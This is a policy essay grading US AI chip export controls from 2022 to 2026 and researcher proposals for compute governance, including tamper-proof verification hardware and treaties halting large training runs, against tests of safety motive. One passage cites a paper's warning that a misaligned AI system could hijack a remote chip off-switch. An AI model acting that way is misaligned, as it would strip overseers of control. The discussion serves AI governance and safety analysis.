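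The rule does not meet the second test either. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce imposed the rule without first giving notice and taking public comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) points out that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards.

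The rule partly meets the third test. As written, it does not meet the fourth, because BIS promises case-by-case review without saying what a data centre or its Chinese customers could do to earn approval. BIS could still publish such terms.

Of the dangers BIS names, weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, a large enough cyberattack could be one, and the theft of algorithms is a commercial or strategic loss. BIS ties these dangers, along with disinformation, to "military- and intelligence-related activities". A terrorist group or a careless start-up could do some of the same damage with the same computing power, but the remote-access rule would cover either one only if it was a company based in a listed country.

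The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it did not write the rule. In its press release, BIS attributes the text and the decision to issue it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The unusual wording followed a public quarrel. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, diplomacy affected when the government issued the rule, whatever the rule's purpose.

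### The grades together

| Rule | Binds own developers | Shared enforcement | Triggers track catastrophic risk | Access for safe conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, chips | Not applicable | Not met: BIS decides alone | Partly met: speed and connections of AI chips, but only for China | Not met: presumption of denial |
| October 2023, chips | Not applicable | Not met: BIS decides alone | Partly met: speed and density, but by destination and headquarters | Not met: presumption of denial for D:5 countries |
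| Equipment, 2022 to 2024 | Not applicable | Partly met: the Netherlands and Japan license their own exports | Not met: ability to make any advanced chip, by destination | Not met: no standard a Chinese factory could meet |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Not applicable | Not met: BIS decides who qualifies | Partly met: training compute for model weights, but country tiers for chips | Partly met: approval for data centres that meet security standards |
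| January 2026 | Not applicable | Not met: American laboratories that BIS can disqualify | Not met: limits fitted to two products and a cap based on American sales | Not met: no condition on the safety of models |
| November 2026 | Not applicable at home; not met abroad, where American companies are exempt from the five-country licence | Not met: BIS decides case by case | Partly met: 12 million TPP, but only for customers from D:5 countries or Macau | Not met: no published terms for approval |

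The six rows of poor grades are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because BIS works under one statute and builds each rule on the one before. A feature missing in 2022 is therefore likely to be missing in 2026 too. The grades count against a safety motive, especially for the January rule, in which BIS wrote detailed conditions for the buyer but none for the models. But they can't show whether the government wanted security or dominance, because a control aimed at one enemy would get almost the same grades as one aimed at staying ahead of everyone.

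### Security against China or a lead over everyone

One argument for rival-specific security is that it explains many of the grades. A government worried about China's army has no reason to limit its own developers or to give Beijing a say in enforcement. It would use nationality as a trigger because it fears a particular country, and it would doubt promises to act safely from any company the Chinese state can give orders to. Dominance fits the same features, so the argument has to rest on provisions that only one of the two aims explains well.

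The November rule's exemption for recommender systems fits a security motive better than a dominance motive, because it spares a profitable business in which ByteDance and Alibaba compete with American companies. The duties that the January rule places on buyers also fit security better. They allow a Chinese internet company to receive H200s but not a military institute, although a government seeking dominance would worry at least as much about the internet company. AsiaOne reported that a military-linked university obtained the chips anyway, which suggests that the screening works badly, but not that it had another aim.

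The exports that the rules leave unrestricted may matter more than any single clause. A French or Japanese developer can buy Nvidia's best chips for use in its own country without an American licence, even if it competes with OpenAI. The Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales to many other friendly countries, but the administration repealed it. A government that wanted a lead over everyone would have had good reason to keep those limits.

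Other provisions are harder to explain as security measures. The January rule's priority for American customers covers every advanced chip the exporter makes, which for Nvidia would include graphics cards for video games, where a short delay doesn't threaten national security. Read literally, the rule would also give priority to a Chinese-owned data centre in Texas, because priority depends on where the customer is. Japanese and British customers get no priority over Chinese ones, though a government building a coalition against China would want its allies supplied too.

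The exemption for American companies in the five countries raises a similar difficulty, because preventing smuggling explains only part of it. A Japanese or German company operating in Malaysia needs a licence, even though the 2025 Diffusion Rule had offered data-centre companies from 18 allied countries the same universal approval as American ones. The November rule spares only American cloud companies the wait, which gives them an advantage over both allied and Malaysian competitors.

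The stricter treatment of chip designers could serve either motive. It could stop a front company in Singapore from ordering chips for a Chinese customer, but it could also slow a genuine Singaporean or Brazilian designer that hoped to compete with Nvidia. How quickly BIS approves such designers would be useful evidence, because a government concerned only with front companies would want to clear the genuine ones promptly.

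The 50 percent cap is a poor way to tell whether a government seeks commercial leadership or is preparing for a military confrontation, even though it looks like the plainest sign of dominance. Either kind of government would compare its own computing power with its rival's. The cap is better evidence against a safety motive.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how these features might combine. Suppose 30 percent of security controls, meaning those aimed at a rival's military, exempt a profitable civilian use, compared with 5 percent of dominance controls. The recommender exemption then favours security by 6 to 1. Suppose also 20 percent of security controls and 60 percent of dominance controls exempt the home country's companies but not those of its allies. The American-only exemption then favours dominance by 3 to 1. If the two features are independent, together they favour security by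 2 to 1. That result is fragile, because the features would cancel out if 10 percent of dominance controls, rather than 5, exempted a profitable civilian use.

On balance, rival-specific security best explains the October 2022 and October 2023 rules, and it also explains the November rule's control on remote access. The five-country provision mixes a security concern about smuggling with a commercial preference for American companies. The January rule is the most mixed, with buyer conditions that address security and supply conditions that serve American customers. The case that Washington is seeking dominance is stronger against those supply conditions than against the controls as a whole.

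### What supporters and critics said

Supporters of the November rule gave both reasons. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and added that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The statement doesn't mention any danger from American AI.

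Johnson thinks the restrictions reflect growing concern about AI's dangers in areas such as hacking and bioweapon design. The official list of dangers partly supports that reading, but only for foreign military and intelligence uses.

ABC News reports that many lawmakers consider the existing controls too weak and full of loopholes. The House had already passed a bill, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to bring remote access under export law. Lawler complained that China could "access our tech through the cloud". His criticism concerns the controls' effectiveness, and a person with any of the three aims could share it.

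The Chinese government made the opposite complaint. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law outside its borders, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far and suppressing China's high-tech industries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

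Guo's charge of long-arm jurisdiction is better founded than the charge of suppressing Chinese industry. A Malaysian data centre may now need American permission to serve a Chinese customer, even though neither company is American and the chips are already in Malaysia. This is the concern behind the second test. The suppression charge fits this rule less well because of the recommender exemption, but it has some force for companies that develop large models for ordinary commercial use.

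Singapore did not dispute the rule's purpose. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that the government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The government was discussing the rule's details with American officials. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. Singapore is in an awkward position because it has to answer for the risk of chips being diverted through its territory but had no vote on the rule.

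Washington issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The two governments were still in a trade truce. Earlier that month, BIS had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports. The Affiliates Rule would extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. A government that thought the Affiliates Rule prevented mass harm would be reluctant to suspend it for the sake of trade. But the Affiliates Rule covers far more than AI chips, so its suspension is only weak evidence about the motive for the chip controls.

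China has not yet carried out its threat. It extended its own pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing wants to see how Washington enforces the November rule before deciding whether to retaliate.

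## The tests applied to proposals from researchers

Researchers have designed chip controls with features that the American rules lack, such as limits on the countries that write the controls and a way for buyers to qualify. No government has enacted any of these proposals in full, so the grades reflect what a proposal would require if a government adopted it as written, not the researchers' motives. A proposal that doesn't address a point is graded "silent". This is weaker evidence than "not met", because diplomacy, for example, may be outside the scope of a paper on chip design.

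### A menu with warnings

Much of this work starts from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which lists options rather than proposing a plan. Its nineteen authors disagree about which options would be desirable. Two matter most for the tests. The first is multiparty control, in which regulators, independent auditors or an international body would approve a large training run by signing it with cryptographic keys. The second is to make access to cloud computing depend on safe conduct. A developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results first. Regulators would set the terms because cloud companies profit from granting access.

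The paper also contains some of the best criticism of its own ideas. It warns that governments could use control over compute to "prop up the powerful", and that companies could capture the regulators. Attackers, or even a misaligned AI system, could hijack a remote off-switch. Multiparty control stops one actor from taking a dangerous step alone, but it lets any veto holder block progress. Because governments can't see what buyers do with chips, export controls target whole countries and organisations. That blocks harmless research, encourages the targeted country to build its own chips, and can leave researchers feeling under suspicion because of where they come from.

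Sastry and colleagues would limit these dangers by exempting small-scale computing and using compute controls only where waiting for harm would be too late. They estimate that AI data-centre chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a narrow control is practical. The paper meets the third test but only partly meets the others, because shared control and conditional access are options that a government could ignore. A government could apply the limits on connecting chips to exports alone and still cite the paper.

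### Bargains between states

Five months later, one of the nineteen authors turned some of these options into an agreement. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that member states make three commitments:

- regulate frontier AI at home, to a common standard aimed at preventing catastrophe;
- share the benefits of AI, especially with members in the Global South; and
- work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, using export controls among other tools.

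The first commitment would bind American developers as firmly as any others. Members would test models before release, and the agreement would restrict only those with dangerous capabilities. Officials would identify which developers to test by monitoring who uses the most cloud computing. In return, poorer members could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help write the terms from the beginning.

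O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their companies directly. Members would instead write the common standards into their own laws, and international inspectors and fellow members would check the results. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and models.

He concedes that nobody yet knows whether such monitoring can work at an acceptable cost. Governments may also be lenient with their national champions, or develop frontier AI themselves and be reluctant to regulate their own projects. He leaves open whether only democracies could join, but says the agreement would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out. Many people in 2024 thought such an industry was a long way off, but it looks closer now that Chinese developers can buy Huawei's chips.

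Belfield proposes four institutions that would build on one another. Under the first, domestic regulation, companies would notify their government before a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and might eventually need its approval to start the run or release the model. The threshold would rise over time to cover only the largest runs. Next, an International AI Agency would set and monitor common safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would then make compliance a condition of large chip exports. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies could carry out their largest training runs in a joint project.

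Belfield gives several reasons why states would consent. States that regulate AI would not want a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut them. Importers would want to keep their supply, because chips go out of date too fast to stockpile. Only a handful of chip-producing countries would have to take part at first. He responds to the objection that the agreement would antagonise China by arguing that current controls cut China off, while his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

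That reply is hard to reconcile with his plans for the agency. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, partly because of the dispute over export controls. A country can't easily satisfy an agency that won't let it join, so the way back exists only if the agency also inspects and certifies non-members.

The joint allied project fits the tests worst. It would restrain American companies by moving their largest training runs into a shared facility. But Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and he lists a clear lead over a Chinese state project among the allied project's possible benefits. He ranks the allied project above private and national projects for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility.

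### A device that rivals could trust

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence.

CNAS proposes using the modules first to enforce American export controls. Early on, inspectors could look for signs of tampering. Later designs would have to resist an owner who was openly trying to break in, which would reduce the need for inspections. The same modules could eventually help developers prove how much compute a training run had used, under domestic rules or an international agreement.

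The offer in this proposal is mainly for American chip companies. If they built the required security features, the Commerce Department would promise them better access to foreign markets, for example by relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. Those customers would benefit too, but they would not have to evaluate their models or report incidents. American agencies would lead the work and coordinate with allies, so the proposal does not meet the second test.

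Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, have a more ambitious aim, which is a device that hostile governments could all rely on. It would work as follows:

1. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor.
2. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can check the work and encrypt the results.
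3. The processors in many devices combine their records and sign a summary, such as a statement that a training run used less than an agreed number of FLOP. Outsiders learn that the statement is true without seeing the model or the exact figure.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its private key and can no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the AI chip.

The guarantee processor could just verify claims, or it could also block work that broke a set of rules. Either way, Chinese and American laboratories would have little trust in a device designed by the other side. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the whole design and its software so that engineers on both sides can examine them.

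A published design can still contain a deliberate weakness that reviewers miss. Cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could vet an existing design together and demand a reason for every choice, or create a new one jointly. If they trusted each other too little for that, each side could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would work only while the two processors gave matching outputs, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other.

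The rivals would also have to trust the factory. Representatives of each side would watch production, and inspectors would closely examine about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 5,000 altered devices, it exceeds 99 percent. But a thief might need only one altered device to steal a model, and inspectors would have one chance in a thousand of picking it. Sampling therefore protects better against a large secret training programme than against theft. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, likewise conclude that no single technique is enough and recommend several layers of defence.

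Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the chip's owner, a group of states or someone else would set the rules. In one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider workable, a few major states would all have to sign each change. Rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a majority could extend the old ones if the group couldn't agree on new ones. No state could impose a rule alone or shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But the state most willing to take risks would decide how strict the rules could be, and smaller states might have a say only as a bloc.

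Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to examine whether rivals would keep such an agreement. They find that it could hold if an unrestrained race carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the first state to break the agreement had a 75 percent chance of winning, and each side valued winning 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

The result depends on how leaders compare catastrophe with defeat. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −1. A state that breaks the agreement can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, so it does better by staying in. If its leaders think catastrophe is no worse than losing, the figure rises to about 1.01 and breaking the agreement is slightly better.

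A worldwide agreement using these devices would meet the first three tests. It would partly meet the fourth, because a leading state could let others run its models on sealed devices without letting them copy the models. The same devices would fail the first two tests if one government put them only in exported chips and wrote the rules itself.

### Halting the largest training runs

Two proposals would stop dangerous training runs everywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, a registry that tracks the chips, and legal controls on their production and export. Any developer whose planned run exceeded a set amount of compute would have to stop.

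Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute as the trigger because tests of a model can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. They would still use tests to decide when to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

The researchers separate writing the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and want the verification to be independent. But they do not name the institution that would start a pause or decide when to end it. That matters for the second test, since whoever could end a pause could choose a moment that suited its own developers. They also do not specify what a country would gain by joining, beyond protection from the danger. They say they do not assume that the political will or the technology already exists.

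The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

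These limits are very strict. The 760 H100s at the threshold of the November 2026 rule would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, and training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times that much compute. MIRI's limit is therefore below the training compute of models that people already use without catastrophe. One defence of the limit is that the pause might last for decades, during which better algorithms would make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

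The treaty passes the first test more clearly than any other proposal, because the country with the most advanced developers would give up the most. MIRI's researchers accept that the United States would lose its lead and that everyone would forgo some benefits of AI. They also see some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than if AI development continues on its present course. Members would keep existing AI systems under monitoring, which partly meets the fourth test. MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign soon. It presents the treaty as a goal and describes stages that could lead to it.

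### Governed chips for open models

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, approaches the subject from the importing countries' side. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that many countries can't train large models and depend on ones they can download and adapt. Restricting those models would push users towards foreign cloud companies or tools that nobody supervises. Gomes would instead let manufacturers sell chips more widely if they built in auditable, tamper-resistant modules. The modules would start with three rules:

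- The chips keep a signed record of any training run above a threshold well below the frontier.
- A model near the frontier runs only on approved devices, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- The chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some abilities if they miss a report.

Gomes writes that these rules don't restrict what people train or how they deploy it. This is right about training, which means a company could train a dangerous model as long as the chips recorded it. The claim about deployment is hard to accept, because if a frontier model runs only on approved devices, people can't freely download and use it. The proposal would therefore keep smaller models open and close the largest.

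Its enforcement plan is more convincing. An international body would oversee the system, and regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would check compliance and handle disputes, so importing countries would do much of the checking themselves. Public funds could also help them buy governed chips for hospitals, farms and schools.

Gomes argues that leading countries would agree because the alternative is a patchwork of laws. In 2025, 42 American states introduced AI bills, and companies facing conflicting rules often ask for a common standard, as airlines have. Governments that already restrict exports would get a more precise tool than an embargo. These arguments explain why Nvidia might want a common standard, but they are less convincing as reasons for Washington to let Mercosur check compliance. Gomes also cites the H20 revenue share as a sign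 that the United States will attach conditions to sales, but that condition was only a payment.

Older chips would remain outside the system for years. Gomes compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer over a long transition. The comparison is reasonable for future data centres but less reassuring if a dangerous model can run on chips that companies already own.

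### The grades

| Proposal | Binds the controlling states | Shared enforcement | Triggers track catastrophic risk | Access for safe conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Partly met: some options cover all large developers | Partly met: multiparty control is an option | Met: large-scale compute, with a case for lower limits in biology | Partly met: audits before cloud access are an option |
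| O'Keefe | Met: members regulate their own developers | Met: international inspectors and peer review | Met: dangerous capabilities | Met: models, computing capacity or money for members |
| Belfield, first three institutions | Met: domestic rules for frontier training | Partly met: an agency likely to consist of American allies | Met: the largest training runs | Partly met: chips for compliant states, but China may be unable to qualify |
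| CNAS | Partly met: modules on all high-end chips, but exports come first | Not met: American agencies lead and coordinate with allies | Partly met: export violations first, training compute later | Partly met: rewards secure chips, not safe models |
| Flexible guarantees, in a worldwide agreement | Met: the same rules for every member | Met: several states approve changes | Met: training compute or test results | Partly met: sealed access to other states' models |
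| Pause Button | Met: a limit for every developer | Partly met: independent verification, but no named authority | Met: training compute, adjusted by tests | Silent |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Met: bans large runs in every member state | Met: rivals verify each other's compliance | Met: training compute, with a very low limit | Partly met: existing systems remain available under monitoring |
| Gomes | Partly met: rules follow new chips anywhere, but older chips escape | Met: international and regional bodies | Met: size of the training run or model | Partly met: requires records and reports, but no safety standard |

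The proposals get much better grades than the American rules, partly because they can be written without political support. A researcher can propose giving an agency the power to inspect sites in Nevada without first persuading any senators.

### Starting from American export controls

Most of these proposals would begin with the controls they hope to improve. O'Keefe says his agreement could at first look much like a new CoCom. Belfield would strengthen the existing export regime before turning it into a bargain. Petrie and colleagues imagine the United States requiring their proposed devices in some foreign data centres, with an international version later, perhaps after a serious AI incident. Even O'Keefe's proposal, which meets all four tests, would therefore depend at first on leverage that one state largely controls.

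That dependence weakens the main penalty, which is expulsion. Expulsion would hurt a member that imports chips, but it is hard to see who would expel the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold chips and chipmaking machines, but both rely on American military protection. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. Those procedures would need to exist before a dispute, since a powerful state has little reason to accept them once it is losing the dispute.

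A government could also praise *Chips for Peace* but stop after the first stage, tightening its export controls and never regulating its own developers or sharing any benefits. The order of the steps is therefore useful evidence of its motives. The leading state's support for the proposal is very weak evidence of a safety motive if all its concessions come at the end, but stronger evidence if it accepts limits at home before it asks others to comply, because it has then given something up.

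Belfield replies that critics should compare his agreement with the current situation. The controls already affect the whole market and have support from both American parties, so adding a bargain would be an improvement. This is a good defence of the agreement and of building on existing policy, but it does not justify a government's adopting the controls alone.

### Taking the hardware and leaving the bargain

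A state can adopt a proposal's hardware without the terms that made the proposal fair. The hardware is easier to adopt because Congress can require it without negotiating with anyone, and a location check works even if the buyer gets nothing in return.

*Conditional export controls on AI chips* describes a small precedent, in which BIS made one type of data-centre approval depend on the operator's ability to verify that chips had not left the approved country. BIS named the signal-delay method as one possible way to verify this. The approval was part of the now-abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and authority over the checks was not shared.

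Researchers recommend such uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location reports could make export controls better targeted and reduce the burden on honest owners. CNAS (2024) hopes that chip features will deter smuggling into China. These aims are sensible, but a government would want to stop smuggling whether it cared about safety, security or dominance, so its adoption of location checks is by itself almost no evidence of which of these motivates it.

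Some parts of a proposal are more dangerous alone than others. Aarne and Petrie point out that a device that only verifies claims gives governments no new power to switch anything off, and that its owner can refuse an illegal demand, whereas an operating licence does give the issuer that power. CNAS adds that governments wouldn't have to use the mechanisms as soon as they were installed. This is convenient for regulators, but a buyer who accepts an unused licensing module has to trust every future government that could activate it.

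Engineers could make the hardware depend on the agreement by building several states' keys into each device, as in Aarne and Petrie's scheme. A state that left the agreement could not then take over the devices. But a state that wanted the hardware without the agreement could install only its own key from the start. Legislators would have to prevent that, for example by barring the Commerce Department from requiring operating licences until an agreement on shared control had taken effect.

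### Belfield's agreement and the bills in Congress

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement shows what partial adoption could look like, because he divides it into four phases. The Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, the three chip bills before Congress, overlap with his phases as follows:

| Phase | What Belfield proposes | What the bills contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A unique identity for each advanced chip and a registry that follows it from factory to destruction | Optional records of exported chips' locations and users |
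| 2 | A record of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits | Periodic audits, as one option |
| 3 | Security features on the chip, possibly including location checks and remote enforcement | Location checks, as one option; no requirement for a kill switch, and no ban on one |
| 4 | Large chip exports only to states that meet an international agency's safeguards | No such agency or safeguards |

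Anyone trying to stop smuggling would think of registries and audits, so the resemblance doesn't mean that the bills' drafters used Belfield's paper. The MATCH Act would press allies to follow America's controls rather than an agreed standard, and the AI OVERWATCH Act sets no terms under which China could qualify for chips. Separate proposals in Congress would regulate American developers, but none of the chip bills depends on them.

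The Chip Security Act differs from Belfield's proposal even in the first phase. This matters because Belfield also leaves access until the fourth phase, so a supporter of the bills could argue that Congress may simply be starting at the beginning. Belfield's registry could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five of the six are American, and the registry would include the chips in their data centres at home. The Act covers only chips abroad, so it leaves out much of the world's AI computing power.

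## Whether keeping a lead over rivals is itself a safety measure

A government could care only about preventing catastrophe and still write chip controls that fail all four tests. Suppose it believes that making powerful AI safe takes time, and that developers skip this work when a rival is close behind. It would want its own developers far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. It would exempt them from the controls, because limits on their chips would shrink the lead. It would keep enforcement to itself, because a rival with a vote on enforcement would use it to catch up. It would restrict customers by nationality and refuse the rival's customers whatever terms they offered, because the rival needs chips to close the gap.

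If many safety-minded governments reason this way, poor grades are weaker evidence of a dominance motive. In the invented example used earlier, 80 percent of safety-motivated controls bind the state's own developers. Suppose half of safety-minded governments accept the argument about leads, and only 20 percent of that half bind their own developers. The overall figure then falls to 50 percent. Domestic limits would be missing from 90 percent of dominance-motivated controls and 50 percent of safety-motivated ones, so their absence would favour dominance by 1.8 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1.

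### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Chip controls slow the rival's developers and so give the controlling state's developers a lead.
2. The leading developers are more careful than the ones they are ahead of.
3. They spend the lead on caution, by testing and fixing their models before they build or release stronger ones.
4. That work makes a catastrophe less likely.

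Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) presents much of this case. It describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has tightened the controls and stopped Chinese developers from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' output), and democracies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington has done nothing and Chinese developers have caught up. Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks Washington could engage China on safety more productively if it had a large lead.

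Much of the paper concerns Anthropic's separate aim of keeping the most capable AI away from the Chinese Communist Party, which the company says already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. This is an argument for security against a particular rival, and it would hold even if there were no risk of AI escaping human control.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how a lead affects developers' caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that developer wins. Safety work takes time, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets a payoff of 0.

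The model also includes enmity, *e*, which runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*. At full enmity, a developer dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival will therefore hold back if *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can choose safety as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

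If full safety takes 12 months of work, the model gives these results:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33 percent |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A developer with a six-month lead over a fully hostile rival can do six months of safety work. It can do more if the rival is less hostile, because that rival takes precautions too.

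Chip controls could therefore lower or raise the risk. A control that lengthened the lead from four months to six would cut the risk from 33 percent to zero if enmity stayed at 0.5, but would raise it to 50 percent if the control also made the rival fully hostile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race.

The model leaves out any reward for finishing early, so the leader has no reason to spend spare time on anything but safety. A real company can use a six-month lead to build a stronger model and win customers, in which case the lead adds no caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, winning brings a large advantage, and the players race however large a catastrophe would be, even though it would hit all of them. A leader that feared losing its place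 might also race.

### Qian and Silicon Ranch

Zilan Qian's post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" challenges the safety case for controls. According to a reply by Silicon Ranch, Qian argues that Americans who equate export controls with AI safety damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls and assumed they would support it. Qian responds with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their situation.

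Silicon Ranch agrees that these researchers were foolish but thinks Qian has misdiagnosed their mistake. According to the post, they reasoned that everyone should support export controls because everyone wants to reduce existential risk, and the controls do this by limiting the spread of powerful AI. They forgot to ask who would still have the technology. People who agree that fewer actors should control powerful AI may disagree about which ones. The post argues that export controls still reduce the risk, even though they create winners and losers.

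The two also disagree about diplomacy. Qian worries that controls antagonise China and make it less willing to adopt safety practices that Americans recommend. Silicon Ranch replies that different organisations can handle controls and diplomacy. The US government and RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers, and some of those talks have succeeded while controls were in force. It adds that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe. The post ranks controls combined with engagement first, controls alone second, and engagement alone last.

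Qian objects to what the controls are called, while Silicon Ranch mostly defends their effects, so both could be right. A control can make a catastrophe less likely even if its drafters wanted something else, and Silicon Ranch notes that supporters include China hawks and protectionists. But the post assumes that limiting the spread of AI makes the world safer. That is true only if the developers who still have it are careful, which depends on the second and third premises.

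Word choice may matter more than Silicon Ranch allows. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* finds that Western writing on AI safety has a large, engaged Chinese readership, including academics and journalists who bring foreign debates into Chinese regulation. Those readers have reason to distrust a field that calls a policy aimed at their country "safety" without explaining how they would benefit.

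### How large the lead is

The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

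The lead in models is much smaller. Anthropic cites estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead, but accepts that these are uncertain. It also reports that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models to themselves, which makes the gap harder to measure. A Brookings article on the two countries' AI strategies puts the gap at "several months or more".

Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up by exploiting loopholes in the controls and by distilling American models. Parrack warns that the American lead would be worth little if China could distil models, steal their weights or copy research secrets. Chip controls do little to prevent any of these, so a government that relied on a lead for safety would also have to protect its laboratories against spies. Parrack notes that these laboratories are not on track to withstand a hostile state.

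The controls seem to have held Chinese developers back. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A Tencent executive said in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term. Brookings also blames a shortage of capital, so the controls explain only part of the lead.

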